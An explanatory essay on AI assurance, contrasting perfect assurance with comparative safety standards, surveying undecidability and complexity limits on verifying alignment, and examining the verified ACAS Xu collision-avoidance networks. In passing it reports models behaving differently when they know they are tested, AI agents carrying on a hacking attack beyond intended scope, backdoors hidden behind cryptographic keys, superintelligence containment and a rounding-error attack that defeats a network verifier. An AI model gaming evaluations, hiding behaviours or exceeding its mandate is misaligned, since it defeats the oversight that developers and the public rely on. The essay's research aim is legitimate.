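# Perfect assurance and relative comparison as standards for trusting AI systems

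## What it means to assure an AI system, and what it can be compared with

AI assurance is the process of giving good reasons to believe that an artificial intelligence system will never behave harmfully, or will do so only very rarely. Developers, regulators and customers want such reasons before they let a system steer a car, read a medical scan or act on a company's computers. One recurring question is whether anyone can be certain that an advanced AI system is trustworthy. If nobody can, a second question is whether it is enough to show that the system is better aligned than the last one, meaning that its aims and behaviour are closer to what its developers and users intend.

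Perfect assurance would mean certainty that an AI system will behave acceptably in every situation it meets. Engineers of flight controls and nuclear shutdown systems use a different standard, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. By their definition, a system is assured when there are "good reasons to believe" that it will not show certain harmful behaviours, or will show them very rarely. The acceptable frequency has to be stated as a number, such as no more than once in a million demands, where a demand is an occasion when the system is required to act.

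Assurance requires a reasoned claim that failures will stay under some bound. For that reason, Bloomfield and Rushby do not count much of the recent work on making AI more reliable as assurance, even where the work has succeeded. A model that fails half as often as its predecessor is better, but it is not assured unless someone has established how often the predecessor failed.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, defines assurance as grounds for "sufficient confidence" that a system will do its job without unacceptable risk while it operates within a defined scope. This definition is less exact about numbers but stricter about the setting. An autopilot has a defined scope, but a general-purpose chatbot hardly does, since its users decide what to do with it.

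Any assurance claim also involves two judgments, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024): how safe the system is, and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. An engineer might be 95 percent confident that a flight computer's failure rate is below one per billion hours, which means expecting to be wrong in one such judgment in twenty. Perfect assurance would need a failure rate of zero and 100 percent confidence.

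### How developers make and test a language model

Many of the AI systems that raise these questions are large language models, programs that produce text and computer code and can also operate other software. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, including web pages. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. Much of the web is false or harmful, and so is much of what the model produces at this stage. Developers therefore train it further, rewarding answers that human reviewers prefer or that a second AI system judges to fit a written list of principles.

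Then they test the model by scoring its responses to questions and tasks, and "red teams" try to provoke it into bad behaviour. Deployment means releasing the model to users, who bring situations that nobody tested.

Older methods of assurance are difficult to apply to AI models because nobody writes down the rules by which a model will answer. For critical conventional software, engineers aim at near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design removes them. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine-learned components, because training is an experiment on a limited (if very large) set of examples and its product is opaque. They acknowledge that researchers have found features inside language models that correspond to recognisable concepts. These findings provide some understanding, but they are far from an account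 of what a model will do in every circumstance.

Testing alone cannot confirm a very low failure rate, because that would take more trials than anyone can run. Some models can also tell when they are being tested (evaluation awareness), so their behaviour in tests may not be representative. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues gave models extra training on texts describing evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that knowing about tests can inflate a safety score.

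### Trusting the component, or limiting reliance on it

A developer can try to make the model itself worthy of trust through careful training, internal guardrails and automated examination. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the trustworthiness perspective. They lean towards what they call the dependability perspective, in which developers trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that check what it does. In a position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they describe a shift of attention from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" and argue that this shift is in the wrong direction.

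Suppose a model draws up a delivery schedule. A short conventional program can reject any schedule that requires a driver to be in two places at once or loads a lorry beyond its limit, so it hardly matters how the model arrived at the schedule. Engineers call such a program a guard, and a strongly assured guard can make up for weak assurance in the model.

Guards work best where checking an answer is easier than producing it. They work less well where the guard needs its own perception of the world. A guard for a self-driving car, for example, must detect where the other vehicles are, which usually requires machine learning again. Guarding a general-purpose model is harder still. A guard on a model that rewrites essays may be unable to distinguish a user who is improving their English from one who is plagiarising. Bloomfield and Rushby expect only weak assurance from general guards of this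 kind. They treat the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum, along which a safety argument relies more or less on the model's own good behaviour.

Because of this distinction, a better model does not necessarily make a system safer. A somewhat worse model may be acceptable if a strong guard is in place. Bloomfield and Rushby fear that, as general-purpose models improve, people who build products on them will come to trust the models and cut back the external checks, making the products less dependable.

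### Four different claims of safety

Someone who calls a system safe may be making any of four claims. The most demanding is a proof for every input:

*for every input x in a stated range, f(x) satisfies S*

Here *f* is the system and *S* is its specification, the precise statement of what it must or must not do. Formal verification means proving such a claim mathematically. The proof shows only that *f* satisfies *S*, so it does not protect against mistakes in *S*. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. The faults were in the requirements or in the hazard analysis behind them. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Nobody has a complete *S* for a general-purpose AI system, and theorems in computer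 science show that no general procedure can decide for every possible program whether it is aligned.

A bounded failure rate is a more modest claim:

*R(new) ≤ T*

*R* is risk, which engineers usually define as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. For a harm of fixed severity, a limit on risk is therefore a limit on how often the harm happens. *T* is an absolute threshold, a limit that does not depend on how risky any other system is. In an invented example from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), an organisation sets a limit of 0.25, testing and field data yield a risk score of 0.18, and the system passes.

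Making the comparison is easy, but justifying the 0.25 limit is hard, and in the example the organisation that wants to use the system chose it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that engineers cannot settle such limits alone and that public deliberation should, much as expert consensus produced aviation's limit of one in a billion. No major jurisdiction has done this for AI, and tasks such as emergency triage have no accident record to base a figure on. Bloomfield and Rushby offer a rough scale, which they call speculative: failure rates of one in a thousand for weak assurance, one in a million for modest, one in a billion for strong, and perhaps one in a trillion where human extinction is at stake.

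The other two claims replace the threshold with a comparison. A comparative standard is a rule that accepts a system if it is at least as safe as, or safer than, something named, and the thing named is the baseline. One form is a claim of improvement:

*R(new) < R(baseline)*

Another is a claim of no deterioration beyond a margin, the margin *m* being how much worse than the baseline a system may be and still pass:

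*R(new) ≤ R(baseline) + m*

Statisticians use non-inferiority testing for claims of this last kind. They estimate the difference between the two systems and the uncertainty in that estimate, and they pass the new system only if the worst plausible difference is smaller than *m*. Failing to find a difference is much weaker evidence, because a test of, say, twenty questions is too small to detect a significant difference between most pairs of models.

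Society can also demand that an AI system be safer than the people it replaces. Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgment that people's tolerance for deaths caused by autonomous vehicles is a hundred times lower than for accidents initiated by human drivers. An autonomous car that was only as safe as a human driver would fall far short of that standard.

### Alignment, capability and risk

A comparison needs a named quantity as well as a baseline and a margin, and people discussing AI can easily confuse three quantities. One is alignment, the degree to which a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Großmann gives the example of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents recognised that the attack went beyond what anyone had intended but carried on with it, and the independent evaluator METR classed the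 incident as misalignment.

AI companies often define acceptable risk through capability thresholds, which are levels of what a system can do that trigger protective measures. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that these thresholds vary so much between companies that outsiders have trouble comparing them. For cyber and biological misuse, it proposes deriving common thresholds from expected harm. The proposal uses capability as a proxy for risk, but the two are only loosely linked. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that company thresholds often don't specify whether the attacker using the model is a novice or an expert, although the danger may differ greatly between them.

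Risk also differs from alignment. Großmann observes that an aligned system may do harm by accident or through effects outside the model, and that a misaligned one may happen to do none. One of his examples is an AI system that helps a drug company optimise how two proteins bind. The help is harmless until a pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction. The same skill then has a dangerous use, though nothing about the system has changed.

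A model can be better aligned than its predecessor and still do more harm. Suppose a new model departs from its instructions half as often per task as the old one. Because it is more capable, people give it four times as many tasks, and each lapse does five times the damage. Expected harm is then ten times as high (½ × 4 × 5). A real example is Claude Mythos Preview, which its developer, Anthropic, judged in 2026 to be its best-aligned model so far but also a higher risk than earlier models.

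Naming the quantity in a word or two is seldom enough. Alignment can refer to instructions, intentions or broader values, and Großmann cites work by Jha and colleagues in which improving one notion of alignment made another worse. Harm also needs a precise definition. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument by Google DeepMind that its system would avoid "severe harm", a term the argument did not define. The reviewers had to supply their own definition before they could proceed: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

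### Four baselines

AI developers compare their systems with different things. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the baselines in use, and each has a counterpart in ordinary life:

- The predecessor: a car maker checks that this year's brakes stop the car as quickly as last year's.
- A human: a supermarket asks whether a self-checkout till makes fewer mistakes than a cashier.
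- A rival's product: a manufacturer shows that its ladder is as steady as the one in the next shop.
- No system: a household thinking of buying a gas heater weighs the danger of fire against a winter without one.

The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose a model gives a would-be attacker about as much help as a competitor's model, slightly more than its predecessor, and far more than an internet search. It passes when compared with the competitor's model, passes when compared with its predecessor if the allowed margin is large enough, and fails when compared with a world without AI. Marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what already exists without it, therefore depends on what a developer counts as already existing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with other available models can be useful, but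 warns against relying on that comparison alone, because the total risk could then grow exponentially as more models are released.

Even a small margin can add up if each new model is compared with the one before it. The developer of the system with a risk score of 0.18 and a limit of 0.25 might drop the limit and require only that each new model score no more than 0.02 worse than its predecessor. The fourth successor could then score 0.26, above the old limit, even though every model passed its test. If the developer kept the original model as the baseline, no successor could pass with a score above 0.20.

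*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates how likely a harm is without language models, using historical rates and case studies, and then works out how much the models add. It notes that there is no such no-system baseline for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes its operators' direction. Without AI there is nothing to lose control of, so the added risk is the whole risk, and someone still has to decide how much of it is tolerable.

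## Theorems that rule out a general test for alignment

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that rules out a single test that could take any program and correctly report whether it behaves as required. Such a test would be the most convenient way to prove a system safe for every input. Several researchers have applied the theorem to AI, and some conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence or verify that one is aligned. The theorem is narrower than those conclusions, and how much it matters depends on which programs someone needs to check.

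### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Rice's proof builds on a result by Alan Turing. In 1936 Turing showed that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could use it to write a new program that takes the text of any program, predicts whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. The new program would loop forever if the prediction was that the other program stops, and it would stop if the prediction was that the other program runs forever. When given its own text, the new program would do the opposite of what the procedure predicted for it. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the procedure cannot exist. Computer scientists call this prediction task the halting problem and describe it as undecidable.

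Rice extended the result from halting to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. No procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property. Behaviour here means what the program outputs for each input, and a property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which can be checked by counting.

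Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, sets out the standard proof, which turns a test for any such property into a test for halting:

1. Take a program that never outputs anything, and suppose that it lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works with "has" and "lacks" exchanged.)
2. Pick a program Q that has the property. One exists, because the property is non-trivial.
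3. Take any program M and any input w, where the open question is whether M halts on w.
4. Write a new program N. Whatever input N receives, it first runs M on w and ignores the result. If that run ever finishes, N goes on to do exactly what Q would do with N's input.
5. If M halts on w, N behaves just like Q and has the property. If M never halts, N never gets past its first stage, outputs nothing and lacks the property.
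6. A test for the property, applied to N, would therefore reveal whether M halts on w. No procedure can do that for every M and w, so no such test exists.

Now take the property "this program never causes harm". A program that outputs nothing has this property, so Q must be a program that causes harm. Suppose M searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture about whole numbers, and Q opens the floodgates of a dam. N then opens the floodgates only if the conjecture is false. Determining for certain whether N is harmless would therefore settle the conjecture, and a universal test for harm would settle every conjecture of this kind.

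### From programs to superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used the same construction in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021). They start from a favourable case in which people have already specified exactly a set of control strategies that would keep everyone safe. Containment then requires a function that predicts whether a program, given some input, will harm humans. The controller must block the program if the function predicts harm and let it run otherwise. They assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any computer program, that its input may be as complex as the state of the world, and that its language includes an explicit operation that harms humans in finite time. They prove that no function can make this prediction for every program and input.

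The paper proves less than its title claims. The theorem concerns a controller that must stop every harmful run and permit every harmless one. A controller that blocked every run it could not show to be harmless would still contain the machine, though it would make the machine less useful. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss complete isolation and object that it would forgo the benefits of superintelligence. They also set aside verification of restricted classes of programs, because they argue that epidemics, poverty and climate change call for machines without such restrictions. That argument rests on a judgment about what people will want to build and does not follow from computability theory.

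Gumbau Mezquita asks whether a guarantee of safety can last. The model is an artificial general intelligence that can compute anything a computer can and can rewrite itself without restriction. Imagine a rule that turns each version of the system into the next. Under that rule some versions keep their safety status and others lose it. "Keeps its safety status after the next change" is then itself a non-trivial property of behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies to it, and no procedure can decide it for every system. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a lasting certificate is available only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. The argument extends to an AI system that supervises another, since a supervisor strong enough for the job would need a certificate too. (Chains of such systems also run into Löb's theorem, a separate limit on what a formal system can prove about its own soundness.)

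This proof makes the strong assumption that a system's next version depends only on what the current version does, and not on how its code or weights produce that behaviour. Ordinary retraining doesn't meet this assumption, because two models that give identical answers can give different ones after the same further training. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorem may also not apply if a developer restricts changes to an approved list. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that one fixed, finite system can in principle be checked, and that no general theorem can settle whether a particular deployed system will become unsafe.

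Two other papers depend even more on how they model AI. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, infer from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any "sufficiently expressive" AI system will behave unpredictably. Their argument therefore applies only to systems that meet that description. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no set of guardrails can catch every forbidden prompt. But the unprovable statement in that proof is about the length of the shortest program that could generate the prompt, which has no evident connection to whether the prompt is harmful.

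### What a limited number of tests can establish

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that a verification procedure can be any two of sound, complete and tractable, but not all three. A procedure is sound if it never passes a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time stays manageable as systems grow. The argument combines Rice's theorem with a limit on testing.

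The argument about testing uses a toy system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 whenever the input exceeds a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95 percent of inputs, so a system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not. These two systems differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, and a tester who tries nothing in that interval cannot tell them apart. For any choice of *n* test inputs, the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems can be placed so that the tests fail to distinguish some systems on either side of it. A tester who refuses to pass any misaligned system must then also reject aligned systems whose thresholds span at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) of the range, which is 5 percent with nine tests.

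The proof assumes that the verifier sees only the system's answers to its queries. Anyone who could open the toy system and read θ would know whether it was aligned. Developers have their models' weights, and formal verification tools work on those weights directly. Billions of weights are far harder to interpret than one threshold, but the difficulty is then in analyzing the information, not in lacking it. Agarwal therefore has a good argument against relying on tests alone and a weaker one against formal verification.

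A small experiment in the same paper shows how a sound and fast checker can fail to certify a whole region. Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region of inputs. The checker calculates a lower bound on the network's output over a given area. It certified areas covering up to 49 percent of the square, but for the whole square it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002. Part of that shortfall may come from the network itself, which was only 95 percent accurate on a grid of points.

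Comparisons between models are limited by the tests they rely on. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. Agarwal accepts that the figure is accurate for an internal test set, but points out that it places no bound on what GPT-4 does with other prompts. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) finds a similar problem in a different mathematical setting. When the number of possible situations is large and the sample is finite, rare situations with heavy losses are systematically under-represented. Nayebi recommends focusing oversight on the situations that matter most for safety instead of spreading it evenly.

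### The Alignment Trap

In the most sweeping claim in this literature, Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Yao reasons that developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for acting well in the world, but that making the result safe would require examples that only such a list could supply. Yao offers five mathematical arguments as confirmation.

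The most solid of these theorems is about how hard safety is to check. Given a logical formula with *m* yes-or-no variables, one can build a system that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on all others. The system is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for every input. Confirming that is a standard hard problem, classed as coNP-complete. A single counterexample quickly refutes the claim, but no known method can always confirm quickly that no counterexample exists.

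Yao shows that the problem is just as hard when the system may fail on a share of inputs below 2^(−*m*), where *m* is the input length in bits, and concludes that a standard of one failure in a billion is unattainable for complex systems. But that limit shrinks as inputs get longer, so the proof covers a one-in-a-billion standard only for inputs of up to 29 bits, which is less than four characters of text. For longer inputs, a tester could check such a standard with several billion random inputs, if those inputs resembled the ones the system would receive in use.

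The other arguments need stronger assumptions. To show that safe systems are rare, Yao supposes that exactly one of all possible functions is safe, although most questions have many harmless answers. To show that training will never arrive at a safe system, Yao takes as an axiom that safe systems form an extremely thin set.

A separate proof that safe networks occupy zero volume among all possible networks appears to be mistaken. It relies on a safety margin that varies continuously with the network's weights, and on the claim that a tiny change can always push a safe network below the required margin. But if a network's margin is above the requirement, continuity implies that every sufficiently small change leaves it safe. In Yao's own simulation, 0.372 percent of 50,000 randomly chosen policies fell under the hazard limit. That fraction is small but not zero, and developers do not deploy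 policies chosen at random.

### Finite models and the cost of checking

Rice's theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory and running time, and a deployed language model has neither. Its context window limits how much text it can take in at once, and it works with numbers of limited precision. Agarwal accepts that such a model falls outside the theorem. Someone could in principle run it on every possible input and inspect the results, but there are more than 10^240 possible prompts of just 100 characters (800 bits). Gumbau Mezquita makes the same point with chess, which has about 10^44 positions, so a perfect analysis exists, but no machine could work through them all.

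For finite systems, then, the obstacle is the time or memory that a check needs. Computer scientists measure a check's difficulty by how this need grows with the size of the thing checked. The table gives the difficulty of several checks, from results that Großmann collects.

| What someone wants to check | Difficulty | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a simple neural network can break a linear rule on a bounded range of inputs | NP-complete | A bad input is quick to confirm, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly |
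| Whether a program with finitely many states obeys a rule about the order of events | PSPACE-complete | Memory needs stay moderate, but running time may explode |
| Whether any input, however long, makes a simplified transformer respond in a given way | EXPSPACE-complete | Memory needs can themselves grow exponentially |
| Whether an arbitrary program with unlimited memory behaves as required | Undecidable | No procedure works in all cases at any cost |

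The transformer result comes from *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025). A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and its central operation, attention, lets each position in a text draw on other positions. The paper studies a simplified version in which each position draws on exactly one other. It proves that a small transformer of this kind can count up to 2^(2^*N*), so the shortest input that triggers a particular response can be extremely long. The count reaches about four billion for *N* = 5 and has 309 digits for *N* = 10.

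The result holds for numbers of limited precision, as on real hardware, and unlike the hardness of NP-complete problems, it does not depend on unproved conjectures. But it requires inputs of unlimited length. With a fixed context window, any bad input is short enough to write down and run, so the problem returns to the NP level. It is still hard in general, but engineers face the same kind of difficulty when they verify small networks for aircraft.

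Großmann stresses that these are worst-case results, meaning that some systems of each kind are very hard to check, but a given system may be easy. For example, programmers can prove that a particular sorting program puts every possible list in order, although no procedure could determine whether an arbitrary program does this.

Yao objects that worst cases are the relevant ones for advanced AI, because a capable system with the wrong goals will search for the rare situations that its developers overlooked. This confuses the worst input with the worst system. A proof for all inputs already covers the worst input, while the complexity results concern the system whose structure makes a proof hardest. Yao's objection would be stronger if training tended to produce systems that are unusually hard to check, or if a system could make itself so. Yao does describe a way to hide a harmful behaviour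 behind a cryptographic key, so that finding it would be as hard as breaking the encryption.

### Systems designed for checking

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem but argue that developers should build systems from proven components instead of trying to judge arbitrary systems after training. Developers would start with a small set of components proved to meet the requirement and join them only by operations that preserve it. Every system built this way provably meets the requirement, and there are infinitely many such systems. Melo and colleagues also require every system to halt within a limited number of steps, because a program that runs forever may never produce an output to judge. They acknowledge that halting allows a procedure to decide whether a system is aligned but does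 not make the system aligned.

In the simplest design by Melo and colleagues, a judge function approves or rejects each of the model's outputs, and the system replaces any rejected output with a harmless default answer. They concede that the main difficulty is then writing the judge. A judge that considers one answer at a time could also miss harm that arises only from a series of acceptable answers.

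Agents make the difficulty worse. A language model stops after each answer, but an agent program calls the model repeatedly, feeds the results back into it, and may let it store notes, use other software and run code it has just written. Melo and colleagues grant that putting a halting model into such a loop can produce a system that is not guaranteed to halt, and that a judge defined for single answers no longer covers the whole system. They propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps, with limits tight enough to make checking practical, not just possible in principle.

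A step limit restores decidability, but safety is still much harder to prove for an agent that works for days with internet access than for a small closed program. The proof needs a mathematical description of the websites, people and other programs the agent deals with. If the agent writes its own programs, someone must check those too, or refuse to run any they cannot clear.

Gumbau Mezquita also objects that no procedure can decide whether a requirement holds across all possible finite configurations, although a procedure can decide whether it holds in any single one. This follows from a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. The objection matters if a certificate has to cover every form that a self-modifying system might take, but much less if a developer freezes and checks each version before releasing it.

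### Whether there is a fixed target to verify

Großmann gives three arguments against treating alignment as a problem that researchers can solve once and for all. The first is that human intentions and values do not supply one fixed target. The second, which relies on the theorems and complexity results, is that even with such a target, nobody can give general guarantees for a complex system in open-ended use. The third is that aligned systems would not be enough to make society safe.

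The first argument applies directly to verifiable-by-design systems, because Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already written the judge function. Großmann sees three obstacles to writing one: people disagree about what the target should be, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want, and the target changes over time, partly because of AI itself. For example, if daily use makes people more comfortable with AI systems that act on their own, a system that would fail today's standard might pass a later one without having changed.

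Even narrow requirements can involve contested choices. Großmann describes a project to remove gender stereotypes from the numerical representations of words. The researchers removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". That was sensible, but they had to decide which associations were stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning. Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI with principles chosen through a fair process, so that nobody has to find the one correct set of values. Großmann considers this more plausible but says people must then agree on what makes a process fair.

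Some specifications are useful even when people disagree about values. People with very different views can agree that an AI system should not help anyone make a nerve agent, and a proof that a system meets that one requirement would be worth having even without a complete definition of alignment. A requirement that changes over time is also less of an obstacle than one that nobody can state, since developers can revise it and repeat the proof, though this takes extra work.

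The third argument is that even a successful proof that one agent is aligned may not extend to a group of agents. Großmann cites work by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of several AI agents achieved their goals more effectively while becoming less aligned. Melo and colleagues can combine proven parts safely only because they restrict themselves to operations that preserve the required property, and nobody has shown that competition or teamwork among agents preserves alignment. Großmann accepts that for narrow tasks developers can set an explicit target, such as restricting an agent to a list of approved actions, and sometimes meet it.

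## A verified aircraft collision-avoidance network, and plans to prove AI safe

Keeping two aircraft apart is a narrow task with an undisputed aim, so it is a good test of how much can be proved about neural networks. ACAS Xu is an experimental system that advises an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that the neural networks in an early prototype met a series of requirements, each for every input in a stated range. Five years later, other researchers found that the same networks could steer an aircraft into a collision.

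### Forty-five small networks

Engineers first stored the system's advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's certified computers. They then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds. It scores five possible advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn of 3 degrees per second. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated in height (nine values).

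A network has 300 hidden units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters (chiefly weights). Each hidden unit calculates a weighted sum *z* of the previous layer's values and applies a function called ReLU:

*ReLU(z) = max(0, z)*

Katz and colleagues wrote ten requirements. One of them is that if an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not answer "clear of conflict". With distance ρ in feet, direction θ and relative heading ψ in radians, and speeds *v* in feet per second, it reads:

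*if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v(own) ≥ 980 and v(intruder) ≥ 960, then score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores*

### Splitting each unit into two cases

A solver tries to find a counterexample, here an input in the stated range for which the network answers "clear of conflict". If it can show that none exists, the requirement holds. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, would do this quickly if the network only added numbers and multiplied them by constants. ReLU gets in the way because its graph bends at zero. The solver can remove the bend by considering two cases for each unit:

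- Active: *z* ≥ 0, and the output is *z*.
- Inactive: *z* ≤ 0, and the output is 0.

Each case is linear, but 300 units have 2^300 combinations of cases, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros, so a solver has to avoid most of the splits.

A network with two hidden units is small enough to work by hand:

*h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂*

Suppose the requirement is that *y* stays below 1.5 whenever *x* is between −1 and 1. Each unit can output at most 1, so *y* is at most 2, which is not enough to prove the requirement. Splitting the first unit settles it:

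1. If the first unit is active, *x* ≥ 0. Then −*x* is at most 0, so *h₂* = 0 and *y* = *x*, which is at most 1.
2. If the first unit is inactive, *x* ≤ 0. Then *h₁* = 0 and *h₂* = −*x*, so *y* = −*x*, which is again at most 1.

Neither case allows 1.5, so the requirement holds for all infinitely many inputs. The second unit didn't need its own split because the first split determined its state. If the requirement had been *y* < 0.5, the first case would have produced a counterexample, such as *x* = 0.7.

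Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, often avoids splitting. They show this on the same two units by asking whether *y* can be at least 0.5 when *x* is between 0 and 1. The solver starts with every value at 0 and raises *y* to 0.5. To keep the sum correct, it raises the first unit's output to 0.5. That output no longer matches the unit's input, so the solver raises the input, and then *x*, to 0.5. The second unit's input becomes −0.5, and its output is already 0, which is correct for a negative input. All the constraints now hold, so *y* can be 0.5 when *x* is 0.5.

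On the aircraft networks, Reluplex split a unit only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10 percent of the units was often enough to settle all the others. The general problem is still NP-complete, so some queries took days.

### What the solver proved

| Requirement | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500 | 45 | Proved for 41; out of time on 4 |
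| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1; false for 35 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| Large vertical separation after a "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |
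| Four further requirements, such as "strong right" for a near intruder approaching from the left | 1 each | All proved |

In total, the solver proved 130 of 171 combinations of network and requirement, refuted 36 and ran out of time on 5. The 42 proofs for an approaching intruder took less than eight hours altogether, while the 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits.

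The two kinds of failure had different causes. In the 35 networks that broke the second requirement, "clear of conflict" could get the worst score even when the intruder was far away and slow. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, and Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, so the requirement was wrong. The failure after a "weak left" was a real fault, because the network's output did not match the lookup table it was meant to reproduce. Engineers planned to retrain the network.

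### Collisions outside the proofs

Even a proved requirement may offer less safety than its wording suggests. The requirement for an approaching intruder applies at distances of up to 1,800 feet, when the two aircraft are closing at more than 1,900 feet per second. If they are at the same height, they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the heading by less than 3 degrees in that time, too little to avoid the intruder. The proof rules out a wrong answer at that moment, but the aircraft's safety depends on the advice it received much earlier.

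Each requirement also concerns a single answer. In flight, the system gives an answer every second, the aircraft moves, and the next answer depends on its new position. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined this whole loop. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that instantly follows every advisory, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. They defined the unsafe outcome as a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

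Bak and Tran's program started from every possible near-collision and worked backwards one second at a time, looking for earlier positions from which the networks' advice would lead to one. To keep the search finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid. When the program found a dangerous path, they replayed it on the original networks without rounding.

The program usually found a real near-collision in less than a minute. In one case the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. Bak and Tran could prove the rounded version safe only under narrower conditions, with the aircraft itself flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. At 964 feet per second they again found a near-collision in the original system.

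Engineers often evaluate collision-avoidance systems by simulating many encounters with and without the system and comparing the number of near-collisions. Bak and Tran warn that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened. Any comparison with a no-system baseline has the same weakness, because an average improvement can hide harm to people who would have been safe without the system.

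Real flights are also harder than Bak and Tran assumed, because sensors are noisy, remote pilots react late, and intruders turn. They chose ideal conditions so that noise or delay could not explain any failures they found. A proof of safety under the same conditions would have been much less informative about real flights.

### When computer arithmetic departs from the proof

Most verifiers prove results about exact real-number arithmetic, but computers store numbers to limited precision and round after each operation. The order of additions can therefore change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A network performs millions of operations, and different software may perform them in different orders.

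Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these rounding errors to defeat MIPVerify, a verifier designed to prove that no change to an image within a small limit can alter how a network classifies it. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just certify it. They then found the permitted variation that came closest to a wrong classification and added tiny random changes until rounding errors made the network misclassify it, even though MIPVerify had certified that no permitted variation would be misclassified. The attack worked on each of five common ways of running the calculations on ordinary processors and graphics chips.

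These images lie so close to a boundary that an ordinary user would rarely meet one by chance, but an attacker can search for them. Jia and Rinard conclude that a verifier that ignores rounding offers no guarantee against malicious inputs. They recommend including rounding in the proof or running networks on coarser numbers that avoid the problem.

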